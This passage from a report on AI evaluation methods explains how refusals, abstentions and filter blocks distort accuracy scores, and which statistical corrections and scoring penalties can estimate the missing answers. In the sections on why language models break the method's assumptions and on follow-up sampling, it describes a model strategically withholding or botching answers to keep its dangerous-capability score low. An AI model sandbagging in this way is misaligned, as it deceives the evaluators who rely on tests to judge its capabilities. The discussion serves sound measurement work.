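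This kind of analysis makes disputes about missing answers specific. Two people may disagree about whether a model would have solved half of the blocked tasks, but they can agree that the ranking depends on that question. The weakness is that someone still has to judge which success rates are plausible, and a developer and a critic may judge differently.

A simpler check is to repeat the whole analysis, handling non-answers in several ways. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) did this for a test of cultural values, which gives 20 models short scenarios, each with two defensible options. The main analysis leaves out refusals and unreadable replies. An alternative fills each gap with the option the model chose most often for the same scenario. The researchers varied the handling of non-answers along with other parts of the analysis, such as whether to keep a duplicated scenario,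 to get 48 versions.

Filling the gaps left by missing replies hardly changed the main result. The coefficient for how well the model rankings agreed across conditions, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.0051. But this was an easy case, because only 1.79% of the English replies were missing. Most of those were blank or unreadable, and only 51 were explicit refusals.

The check also left out the hardest gaps. Of the 2,658 missing English replies, Didenko and colleagues could fill only 1,518. The other 1,140 match the 38 cases in which a model gave no usable reply to a scenario in any of its 30 runs, so there was no most common choice to use. Three of the models lost 11 scenarios each, about 5% of the test. Filling those gaps first with one option and then with the other would have been a stricter check. Using a model's most common choice assumes that its missing replies would have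 been like the ones it gave, and that assumption is in doubt.

### Unreadable heart scans

Medical researchers have long argued about a similar problem. A computed tomography (CT) scan can show whether a patient's heart arteries are narrowed, and researchers check its accuracy against a catheter examination. Some scans are unreadable, and leaving them out makes CT look better than it is for a patient who doesn't yet know whether their scan will be readable.

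Schütz (2013) measured the effect of counting unreadable scans as errors in 26 studies with 2,298 patients. *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, a doctoral thesis based on a 2012 article in the medical journal BMJ, uses a table with separate rows for positive, negative and unreadable scans. It then counts an unreadable scan as a missed case if the patient was ill and as a false alarm if the patient was healthy. This rule, called intention to diagnose, lowered the sensitivity (the share of ill patients whom the scan identifies) from 98.2% to 92.7%. A positive scan was 9.1 times as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one before the rule was applied, and 4.4 times as likely afterwards.

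Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, argued that the intention-to-diagnose rule is too harsh. If the chance of an unreadable scan depends only on whether the patient is ill, the readable scans are a fair sample of both the ill and the healthy patients, and leaving out the unreadable ones gives nearly unbiased results. In their simulations, the rule underestimated both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the scan clears). They then analysed the same 26 studies in five ways.

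| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Statistical model for missing results | 98.0% | 87.5% |
| All counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| All counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Intention to diagnose | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Every simulation was built on Ma and colleagues' assumption, so the simulations show only that leaving scans out works when that assumption holds. Real scans may not satisfy it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to sources of bias, notes that calcium deposits in the arteries often make scans unreadable. Patients with heavy deposits may also be harder to diagnose even when their scans are readable. The guide recommends the intention-to-diagnose rule and warns that excluding ambiguous results can leave a sample of unusually clear cases.

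As with AI models, part of the dispute is about what to measure. A doctor choosing a test counts an unreadable scan as a failure, while an engineer studying the accuracy of readable images can leave it out.

Some researchers still leave out unreadable scans when they report accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, a study of 95 candidates for a heart valve replacement, reports an accuracy of 85% after excluding 28 patients whose scans were too poor for a diagnosis. Counting all 28 as wrong would lower the accuracy to 60%, and counting them all as right would raise it to 89%.

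### Inconclusive bullets

Forensic science has an even closer parallel, because examiners can decline to reach a conclusion. Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun. They can report an identification, an elimination or an inconclusive result. Researchers test examiners with samples whose origin is known. Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas note in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* (2021) that most of these studies have found very low error rates.

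A study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory recorded 20 false identifications in 2,842 decisions about bullets from different guns, an error rate of 0.7%. US prosecutors and judges have relied on such figures. But some examiners did not return all of their comparisons. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, estimate that at least 17.9% of the comparisons of bullets from different guns were missing. On their assumption about how many comparisons each examiner received, the error rate could be as low as 0.6% if none of the missing comparisons were false identifications, or as high as 18.4% if all of them were.

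Khan and Carriquiry used a simulation to show how misleading the reported rate could be. They gave 173 imaginary examiners 20 comparisons each and assumed that the examiners left blank 87% of those they would have got wrong. The observed error rate was again 0.7%, and the results also matched the real study's published counts of examiners with no errors, one error or several. The error rate on all the comparisons, including the blank ones, was 3.6%, about five times as high.

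This simulation is a demonstration, not an estimate of the real error rate. It did not fit data that the study's researchers released later, in which every false identification came from an examiner who had returned all the comparisons. Another study, on palm prints, gives weak evidence that less accurate examiners leave more comparisons unanswered. In that study, examiners working outside the United States were less than a fifth of the participants but made half of the false identifications, and they were also more likely to leave over half of their comparisons unanswered.

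Khan and Carriquiry counted inconclusive results as correct, as most published studies do, so that only the blank responses would affect their figures. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) shows how much that choice affects the results. The table gives the paper's results from the FBI and Ames bullet data for examiners who were willing to rule out a match from fine marks alone.

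| Inconclusive results | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Left out | 1.8% | 4.6% |
| Counted as errors | 58% | 25% |

Critics of the usual practice argue that an inconclusive result can be a mistake, since every pair of bullets in the study either came from the same gun or did not. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, add that examiners may have an incentive to answer "inconclusive" on the hardest comparisons, because that answer can never raise the study's error rate. Others think inconclusive results can be ignored when calculating error rates. One reason not to count them as mistakes is that some marks are too poor for anyone to judge, and an examiner who says so is doing the job properly.

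Cuellar and colleagues recommend a rule from the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical tests that gives worst-case bounds. The tester counts every inconclusive result first as an identification and then as an elimination. For cartridge cases in the FBI and Ames study, this puts the rate of false identifications between 0.92% and 51.4%, and the rate of false eliminations between 1.76% and 25.6%. These ranges are too wide to show how accurate examiners would be if they had to decide. However, 51.4% is not a realistic estimate of how often examiners wrongly match evidence to a gun, because an examiner who reports "inconclusive" has not claimed a match.

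Some inconclusive results come from a rule rather than from doubt. The FBI does not let its examiners rule out a match from fine marks unless they have access to a gun of the same make and model. FBI examiners did not take part in the study, but other laboratories may have similar rules. Among participants who never ruled out a match in this way, the rate of false identifications is 0.4% if inconclusive results count as correct. Leaving those results out raises the rate to 100%, because when the guns were different, every definite conclusion these participants reached was wrong. A model whose developer forbids one kind of answer would produce similarly meaningless scores.

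Luby and Kadane propose dividing the inconclusive results between the examiners and the test items. If two of eight examiners call everything inconclusive and the other six always decide, the cause lies with those two examiners. If all eight call the same item inconclusive and decide on every other, the cause lies with the item. Real results fall in between, and the share to attribute to the examiners is

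examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance),

where the variances measure how much the rate of inconclusive results differs from one examiner to another and from one item to another. Only the examiners' share then counts as potential errors.

An AI tester could apply the same calculation to a table of models and questions. A question that every model declines may be unanswerable or badly worded, but if only one model declines it, the cause is more likely to be that model or its filter. However, models trained in similar ways may refuse the same answerable questions, and the calculation would then wrongly attribute those refusals to the questions.

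## Which statistical corrections can estimate the missing answers?

A tester who needs a single figure for forced-answer accuracy rather than a worst-case range must either assume something about the missing answers or collect some of them another way. Statisticians have developed both kinds of method for surveys, school examinations and medical studies. Most of these methods work for AI tests with little change, but they can give precise but badly wrong results when their assumptions fail.

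### Weighting the answers a model gave

Inverse-probability weighting makes each answer stand for similar questions that the model left unanswered. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that the model answers question *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The estimate is

(1/*N*) × ∑ *y*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ, summed over the answered questions.

In the earlier example, Model B answered all 60 easy questions, so each of those answers has a weight of 1. It answered 10 of the 40 hard questions, or one in four, so each of those answers has a weight of 4. It got 51 easy questions and 3 hard ones right, so the estimate is (51 + 4 × 3)/100 = 63%.

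This estimate assumes that answers are missing at random among questions of the same difficulty. Suppose instead that a filter withheld 30 hard questions in a field where B is strong, and that B would have got 24 of them right. B's true accuracy would then be (51 + 3 + 24)/100 = 78%, 15 points above the estimate, even though the observed answers are the same.

Weighting also needs positivity, and it becomes unreliable well before positivity fails. If B had answered only one hard question, that answer would have a weight of 40, and the estimate would be 91% if the answer was right or 51% if it was wrong.

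Filter blocks often cause this problem because they remove whole subjects, as they did with pathogens in LatchBio's tests of Claude Fable 5.1. A tester can leave out subjects with too few answers, which statisticians call trimming, but the result then covers only the remaining subjects. In some versions of their analysis of cultural values, Didenko and colleagues similarly dropped scenarios with fewer than five usable replies.

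### Predicting the missing answers

Imputation fills the gaps with predictions. The tester uses the answered questions to build a model of correctness, which gives each question a predicted chance *q*ᵢ of a right answer, and then averages the predictions:

(1/*N*) × ∑ *q*ᵢ, summed over all questions.

If difficulty is the only feature, Model B's predicted accuracy is 85% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, and the estimate is again 63%. The two methods give different results when the tester uses many features, such as subject, question length and other models' results. Weighting then depends on accurate predictions of which questions get answered, while imputation depends on accurate predictions of which answers are right, including on kinds of question the tested model rarely attempts.

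The doubly robust estimator combines the two. It starts with the predictions and corrects them with the weighted errors on the answered questions. If *a*ᵢ is 1 for an answered question and 0 for an unanswered one, the estimate is

(1/*N*) × ∑ [*q*ᵢ + (*a*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) × (*y*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)].

For unanswered questions the second term is zero, so the missing *y*ᵢ is not needed.

If the tester's model wrongly predicts that B gets 50% of hard questions right, imputation alone gives 71%. But B got only three of the ten hard questions it attempted right, two fewer than the model predicted. Multiplying this shortfall by the weight of 4 lowers the estimate by eight points, to 63%. If the model correctly predicts 30% but the tester mistakenly uses a weight of 2, the shortfall is zero and the estimate is still 63%. If both are wrong, with a prediction of 50% and a weight of 2, the estimate is 67%.

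So the method still works if either model is wrong, but not if both are. It also doesn't correct for answers that are missing not at random. If B would have got 24 of the 30 withheld questions right, the doubly robust estimate is also 63%, which is 15 points too low.

Testers can underestimate the margin of error when questions are related. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) studies missing human ratings of chatbot replies, where one user may rate several replies and those ratings form a cluster. It shows that the doubly robust estimator still works for clustered ratings, but that the tester has to calculate its uncertainty from whole clusters, not single ratings. AgentHarm's tasks are also clustered, since its 440 tasks are variants of 110 base tasks. If a model always did equally well on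 all four variants of a task, the test would contain only 110 independent results, and the true standard error would be twice the one calculated by treating all 440 results as independent.

### The counterfactual score

Choe and colleagues used these methods to estimate the counterfactual score of classifiers that abstain, treating each abstention as a hidden prediction. Their estimates rely on missingness at random and positivity.

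The counterfactual score measures knowledge, not judgement about when to abstain. In one of the paper's examples, two classifiers abstain on the same 40% of inputs. Classifier A would have got 80% of those right and classifier B only 60%, so A has the higher counterfactual score (0.90 to 0.80). An older score, which gives credit for withholding wrong predictions, ranks B higher (0.72 to 0.66) because more of B's withheld predictions were wrong.

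To check the estimators, Choe and colleagues simulated a task in which they knew every hidden prediction. Points in a square belong to one of two classes, separated by a straight line, with 15% of the labels flipped at random. One classifier uses the correct line and the other a curved boundary. Each abstains 80% of the time near its own boundary and 20% of the time elsewhere. The linear classifier's counterfactual score was 0.86 and the curved one's was 0.74, but their selective scores were 0.86 and 0.81. Scoring only the revealed predictions reduced the gap from 0.12 to 0.05.

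They repeated this 1,000 times with 2,000 points each time and counted how often a 95% confidence interval for the gap missed the true value. A sound method should miss about 5% of the time.

| Tools for predicting abstentions and scores | Imputation | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Random forests (averages of many decision trees) | 64% | 14% | 5% |
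| A combination of several flexible methods | 91% | 3% | 5% |

With the combined methods, the weighted intervals were also reliable, but they were twice as wide as the doubly robust ones. In the first row, neither linear model could fit abstentions that cluster around a boundary, so both parts of the doubly robust estimator were wrong. Its intervals were narrow but missed the true value every time.

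In these runs, every point had at least a 20% chance of a revealed prediction. When Choe and colleagues reduced that minimum, the doubly robust intervals began to miss the true value more than 5% of the time. The 20% figure applies only to this simulation, but testers can expect the intervals to become unreliable as positivity weakens, before the chance of an answer reaches zero.

They then compared image classifiers on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. Their score rewarded well-judged confidence as well as correct labels, and they could check their estimates against the hidden predictions.

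- The first comparison used one classifier with two confidence thresholds. The stricter version answered 20 percentage points fewer images and had a selective score 0.06 higher, although the underlying predictions were identical. The interval for the difference in counterfactual scores ran from −0.005 to 0.018, which correctly includes zero.
- In the second, the same classifier abstained at random, with two different rules for how often. The interval ran from −0.014 to 0.008, again including zero.
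- The third compared two classifiers whose scores really did differ, by −0.029. The interval ran from −0.051 to −0.028, so it had the right sign but only just included the true value.

The first comparison broke the positivity condition because its fixed threshold meant that predictions for some images were never revealed. Choe and colleagues explain that the comparison still worked because the two versions withheld overlapping sets of images and had similar average scores on them, 0.604 and 0.576. The errors in the two estimates probably cancelled out. A tester can't count on that when comparing two unrelated models or estimating a single model's score.

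For such fixed rules, Choe and colleagues propose a change in policy. A regulator could require a company to give evaluators a version of its classifier that outputs its hidden prediction in an agreed fraction of the cases where it would normally abstain. This would provide the randomness that the method needs without making the company reveal every prediction. As motivation, they cite a US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance system, which in 16 incidents handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash. They argue that such handovers make a system's safety record look better than it is.

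An AI developer could do the same with a safety filter by letting a random 10% of blocked requests through for an approved tester. If the filter blocked 300 of 1,000 questions, the tester would get answers to about 30 of them, each with a weight of 10. Those answers would give a rough estimate of accuracy on the blocked questions, which the other 700 answers might not provide.

### Why language models break the conditions

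A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a question in one run and answer it in the next. Repeating each question can therefore restore positivity (a nonzero chance of getting an answer) for some abstentions and refusals. Repetition helps much less when a filter blocks the same question nearly every time.

Weighting can also fail when a model's answers vary between runs. Choe and colleagues prove that predictions are missing at random by treating the hidden prediction for each input as fixed, so that chance affects only whether the classifier reveals it. But a model that reasons in writing may find a convincing solution in one run and not in another, and answer only when it finds one. Suppose it answers a question in four of ten runs, is right each time, and would have been wrong in the other six. Weighting its answers gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for that question,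 but its forced-answer accuracy is 40%.

The proof also requires test data independent of the training data. If some benchmark questions leaked into training, a model may answer those it has memorised and skip the rest. The answered questions will then look like a fair sample of their subject when they are not.

Strategic refusals violate the missing-at-random condition because the model chooses which questions to refuse based on whether it could answer them. Suppose a model could answer 80 of 100 similar-looking virology questions but withholds 60 of those answers to keep its score low. It attempts the other 40 questions and gets 20 right. Weighting, imputation and the doubly robust estimator all put its accuracy at 50%, 30 percentage points below the truth. Ordinary abstention makes the estimates too high, because the model skips questions it would fail and the remaining sample is easier.

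Describing the questions in more detail doesn't solve this. If the tester treats every question as its own category, they have no answers to learn from for a question the model always refuses. More detail makes it easier to believe that answers are missing at random, but it also makes positivity harder to satisfy.

### Modelling the reason for the gaps

When answers are missing not at random, a tester can try to model the process that hides them. *FLOSS* (2025), a paper on training a shared model with data from many users' devices, notes that unbiased conclusions require assumptions in this situation. The methods differ in what they make assumptions about.

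A selection model describes both the answer and the decision to give it. The economist James Heckman published the best-known version in the 1970s, and economists have used it to study wages. Applied to a test with graded scores, it has two equations:

- the model answers if *g* + *u* > 0
- its score would be *h* + *e*

Here *g* and *h* depend on observed features of the question, while *u* and *e* are unobserved influences that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*. The average score among answered questions is then

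*h* + *ρσ* × *φ*(*g*)/*Φ*(*g*),

where *σ* is the spread of *e*, and *φ* and *Φ* are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The second term is the selection bias. It is largest for kinds of question that the model seldom answers, and it vanishes if *ρ* is zero. Subtracting it leaves *h*, the expected score on all questions of that kind.

When answers are scored right or wrong, a similar statistical model uses two normal variables with correlation *ρ*, and a threshold on each determines whether the AI model answers and whether it is correct. A positive *ρ* means that the AI model tends to skip questions it would get wrong. Model B answered 70% of its questions and got 54% of the total right. If we ignore question difficulty, its accuracy when forced to answer every question would be 77% for a *ρ* of 0, 67% for 0.5, and 83% for −0.5. All three values fit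 B's totals equally well, so we can't tell from them which is correct.

To estimate *ρ*, the tester needs an outside variable that changes whether the model answers but not how well it would do. A randomly assigned instruction might work. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions under a relaxed instruction and gets 63% of all the questions right. Under a cautious instruction, it answers 60% and gets 48% of all the questions right. If the cautious instruction only removes answers and doesn't change the rest, the model is right on 80% of the questions it answers under both instructions and 50% of those it answers only under the relaxed one. The 10% it never answers are probably harder still. If it would get between 30% and 50% of them right, its forced-answer accuracy is between 66% and 68%.

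That last step is extrapolation, which Heckman's model bases on an assumed normal distribution. The instruction also has to leave the answers themselves unchanged, which is doubtful if it makes a model reason for longer. The agent software, or harness, is an even less reliable outside variable. Fable 5.1 refused far more often in one harness than in another, but a better harness may also help a model solve the task.

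*FLOSS* uses a different kind of outside variable, a shadow variable, which is related to the missing value but does not separately affect whether that value is missing. If a model abstains when it is unsure, another model's result on the same question might qualify, because it indicates how hard the question is and the tested model never sees it. That result would not qualify if a filter blocked biology questions and the other model was unusually good or bad at biology.

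Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, applied the two-threshold model to language models. They asked every declined question again with an instruction to answer, which gave them the missing results without the need for an outside variable. They then used these results to estimate how strongly declining and error go together, which they report as a rank correlation called the Refusal Index. The index averaged 0.48 for five models on questions drawn from Wikipedia, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.5. If B abstained as those models did, 67% would be a better estimate than 77%.

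Pan and colleagues found that the normal model fitted their results better than three alternatives, but this is weak support. Once they fix the shares of declined and wrong answers, only one number in each result can vary, and the normal model can match any value of it by adjusting *ρ*. Better evidence is that the index was more stable than SimpleQA's F-score when they used four prompts to change how often five models declined. The index varied by about 9% around its average, compared with 22% for the F-score. They caution that the method may not work when models refuse for safety reasons.

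A pattern-mixture model makes the assumption easier to see. It treats answered and unanswered questions as two groups, so that

forced-answer accuracy = coverage × selective accuracy + (1 − coverage) × accuracy on the missing questions.

The tester assumes a difference in accuracy between the skipped questions and similar answered ones. For Model B's hard questions, assuming no difference gives 63%, the same estimate as weighting, and assuming accuracy is 50 points higher on the skipped ones gives 78%. Tipping-point analysis varies this difference until the conclusion changes.

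Earlier tests can suggest a realistic value. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that encourage abstention and asked for a best guess after every abstention. Its published rates for three models on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many on obscure subjects, imply that accuracy was 36 to 45 percentage points lower on withheld questions than on answered ones. This range excludes one case in which a model answered almost nothing. A tester could use the range for a similar model that abstains on similar questions. It would be a poor guide to a filter, because a filter doesn't react to whether the model knows the answer.

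### Skipped questions in examinations

Examiners have long had to decide how to score the questions that students skip. Many use item response theory, which estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. The chance that person *i* answers question *j* correctly is

1/(1 + exp(−(*a*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ))),

where *θ*ᵢ is ability, *b*ⱼ is how easy the question is, and *a*ⱼ is how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers.

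*Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data With Item Response Theory (IRT)*, from the testing organisation ETS, says that most international studies treat skipped questions either as wrong or as missing. Neither method accounts for a student's general tendency to skip questions, which an exam's rules can encourage. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) describes tests that penalise wrong answers more than skipped ones, where the skipped questions carry information about what the student knew.

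Holman and Glas (2005), in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, estimate how far an analyst can ignore missing answers and correct for those that can't be ignored. They add a second trait to the model, the tendency to respond, which has an equation of the same form as the one for ability and may be correlated with ability. If stronger students also tend to answer more questions, the model uses a student's pattern of skipping as evidence about ability. *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (2019) uses this correlation to judge whether an analyst can ignore the missing answers, and separates questions a student skipped from those at the end that the student never reached. An AI agent that runs out of time or tokens leaves questions unreached.

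In simulations reported in *Modeling nonignorable missing data processes in item calibration* (Glas and Pimentel, 2006), ignoring informative gaps clearly increased estimation errors, and modelling the tendency to skip removed most of the increase. But the result depends on why people skip. *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* distinguishes skipping that depends on a general tendency, on what the answer to the particular question would have been, or on both. It warns that users may overestimate how well the corrections perform.

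The two-trait model assumes that, among test-takers with the same ability and the same tendency to respond, skipping a question is unrelated to whether they would have got it right. But an AI model that abstains well skips exactly the questions it would fail. It can have the same ability and coverage as a model that skips at random, and the correction would treat both alike. A single ability trait also can't represent a model that is strong in biology and weak in physics, so a filter on biology would still distort its score.

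Researchers have only partly applied these methods to language models. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) uses a two-stage version whose first stage estimates how likely a model is to refuse each question. It measures political bias, though, so its questions have no right answers to recover.

Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, estimate ability from large tables of results, including one with 2,211 models. They treat refusals as missing answers and do not model the tendency to refuse. In one simulation, they hid every wrong answer to some of the questions. Their method still ranked the models well, while a standard program failed to produce a result. But they applied the same rule to every model. A filter that affects only one model is a harder case because it can change that model's rank.

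### Asking again

A more dependable approach is to collect some of the missing answers. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed this for mail surveys in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (2004), an excerpt from their 1946 paper. Researchers send everyone a questionnaire, then interview in person a random sample of those who don't reply. Interviews are expensive, but the sample is enough to represent everyone who didn't reply.

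For an AI test, the estimate is

coverage × selective accuracy + (1 − coverage) × accuracy in the follow-up sample.

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions and gets 560 right. The tester picks 60 of the 300 missing questions at random and gets answers to all of them, perhaps from a version without the filter. Of these answers, 24 are right. Each follow-up question represents five missing ones, so the estimate is (560 + 5 × 24)/1,000 = 68%. The random choice of 60 questions adds a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Without the follow-up, the worst-case bounds would be 56% and 86%.

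Because the tester chooses the follow-up questions at random, the chance of selection is known, and positivity and missingness at random hold by design among the missing questions. This method therefore does not need to assume that the missing questions resemble the answered ones. It does assume that every follow-up question gets an answer, and that the new way of asking gives the answer the tester wants to measure.

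Full response is rare in surveys. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes how Statistics Canada telephoned a random 75% of the people who had not responded to one round of a survey, and 50% in another. Many still didn't respond. In the paper's simulations, improved estimators avoided most of the extra bias from telephoning fewer people, but not the bias that remained even when everyone got a call. The error stayed if response depended on something nobody had recorded, such as how busy people were.

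In the example with 60 follow-up questions, suppose the model still doesn't answer 15 and answers 24 of the other 45 correctly. The accuracy in the follow-up sample is between 40% and 65%, and the overall estimate is between 68% and 75.5%, before adding the margin of error. Pan and colleagues counted any answer still missing in their second round as wrong, which gives only the lower end of each range.

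Zong and colleagues repeated every question whose answer had been withheld, so their results show what a complete follow-up can reveal. The table gives figures for GPT-5 mini on PopQA under two prompts. All figures except coverage are calculated from the published rates.

| | May say "I don't know" | I-CALM prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 29% | 56% |
| Selective accuracy | 78% | 65% |
| Accuracy on withheld questions | 36% | 20% |
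| Forced-answer accuracy | 48% | 45% |

With a plain prompt, the model answered 97% of the questions and got 47% of those right. Its selective accuracy ranged from 47% to 78% depending on the prompt, although its forced-answer accuracy hardly changed. The remaining three-point difference in the table is larger than expected by chance on a test of this size, so the prompt's wording probably had a small effect on the answers.

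Changing how a question is asked can have larger effects. A model told to guess may answer carelessly. A helpful-only version has different weights, and multiple-choice options can give away answers that a model couldn't produce by itself, as the WMDP study's change of format illustrates. A tester can check for such effects by also using the new method on a random sample of the questions that the model answered normally. If accuracy on those falls from 80% to 74%, the method itself seems to lower accuracy by six points, and the follow-up result is probably too low as well. The effect may still be larger or smaller on the missing questions.

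The follow-up sample can be smaller if the tester has useful predictions for all the missing questions. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) uses this approach for human ratings. A language model rates every item, people rate only some, and a doubly robust estimator combines the two sets of ratings. For blocked questions, the fallback model's results could serve as the predictions. Because the tester knows exactly how likely each question was to be selected for follow-up, poor predictions would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it.

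Follow-up sampling fails if the model can choose to do badly in the second round. A model that withheld answers to keep its score low could give wrong answers when forced to reply, and the tester would count them as evidence that it lacked the ability.

Which correction to use depends on why answers are missing. If a test has answers missing for several reasons, the tester can correct each group of non-answers separately and add the results.

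| Cause of the non-answers | Usable correction | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Random technical fault | Run the question again, or use selective accuracy | The fault is unrelated to the question |
| Abstention | Ask for a best guess on a random sample of the gaps | The instruction to guess does not change the quality of the answers |
| Refusal from the model's training | Follow up with a helpful-only version | The retraining did not damage the relevant skills |
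| Filter that blocks some questions of every kind | Weighting or a doubly robust estimate | Blocked and answered questions of the same kind are equally hard for the model |
| Filter that blocks a whole subject | Follow up with the filter off, or limit the claim to other subjects | The developer gives access to the unfiltered model |
| Strategic withholding | No reliable single estimate, so use worst-case bounds | The answers the model did give are genuine attempts |

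## Can scoring rules stop selective answering from paying off?

Testers apply statistical corrections after a model has withheld answers, but they can also change how much the model loses by not answering. The usual method is to deduct points for wrong answers, so that a model gains by answering when it is likely to be right and by abstaining when it is not.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and a non-answer scores 0. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, giving it earns on average

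*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*.

This is better than the zero for not answering when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty *L* | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

With no penalty, the score is overall accuracy and any guess is worth making. The AA-Omniscience index uses a penalty of 1.

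The same threshold applies to a whole test. A model with *c* right and *i* wrong answers scores *c* − *Li*, which is above zero only if its selective accuracy exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, a model has to get more than 75% of its answers right to beat one that never answers.

### Penalties in examinations

Examiners have used such penalties for about a century. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, dates the rule of subtracting wrong answers from right ones to 1920. The rule was meant for true-or-false questions, where a student who guesses blindly gets about one right answer for each wrong one, so the subtraction cancels the lucky guesses. The main criticism has been that the rule assumes students either know an answer or guess blindly, when many have partial knowledge.

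Formula scoring extends the idea to questions with *k* options by setting the penalty at 1/(*k* − 1). The threshold is then 1/*k*, the chance that a blind guess is right. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* (Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues, 2017) describes Dutch medical tests in which students lost 1 point for a wrong answer on a question with two options and a quarter of a point on one with five.

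A penalty of this size removes the expected gain from blind guessing but doesn't turn it into an expected loss. A student who can rule out even one option has a better than 1/*k* chance of being right, so answering raises their expected score. *To Guess or Not to Guess*, an analysis of these formulas, concludes that a student who wants the highest expected score never does better by leaving a blank, although test instructions usually discourage guessing.

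In the experiment reported in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, every participant answered every question when wrong answers carried no penalty. When there was a penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although the two groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Among participants with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

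A much larger study, *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025), compared 5,914 medical students' results on an old Dutch test, which had a penalty and a "?" option, with their results on a new one that had neither. Among students with the same score on the old test, those who had left more questions blank generally did better on the new one, which suggests they knew more than their old score showed. The effect was about twice as large for first-year students as for fifth-year students, and it varied between groups of students in the same year.

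A score that includes a penalty for wrong answers depends on willingness to take risks as well as on knowledge. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues gave 298 students one test with a penalty and another without. Scores were more reliable without the penalty (0.80 and 0.82 on the two sets of questions, against 0.73 and 0.77 with it). But they also mention the argument that knowledge is only useful if a student is willing to use it, which favours the penalty. Customers of AI models may well want the score to reflect a model's judgement about when to answer, but a tester who wants to measure capability does not, because a penalty can rank a cautious model below a bolder one that knows less.

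### Why most AI tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models give false but plausible answers partly because tests don't penalize wrong answers. In their account, a model first learns to imitate a large body of text. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to learn this way. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say that it doesn't know, but developers judge their models by tests that discourage this.

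"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that if a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. A model that admits uncertainty will therefore score lower on average than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks score "I don't know", and nine gave it no credit. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four benchmarks and finds that none rewards abstention. On MMLU's four-option questions, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

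OpenAI's 2025 post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The last four rows below are calculated from its figures.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |
| Penalty of 9 | −212 | −651 |

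On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as gpt-5-thinking-mini. Any penalty above about 0.04 per wrong answer reverses the order. The two-point lead is poor evidence that o4-mini knew more, because gpt-5-thinking-mini would have matched it by getting 4% of its skipped questions right. With a penalty of 1 or more, both models would have scored higher by never answering. But nobody had told the models about a penalty, so the table shows how a penalty changes their ranking when their answers stay the same, not how they would respond to it.

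### Open rubrics

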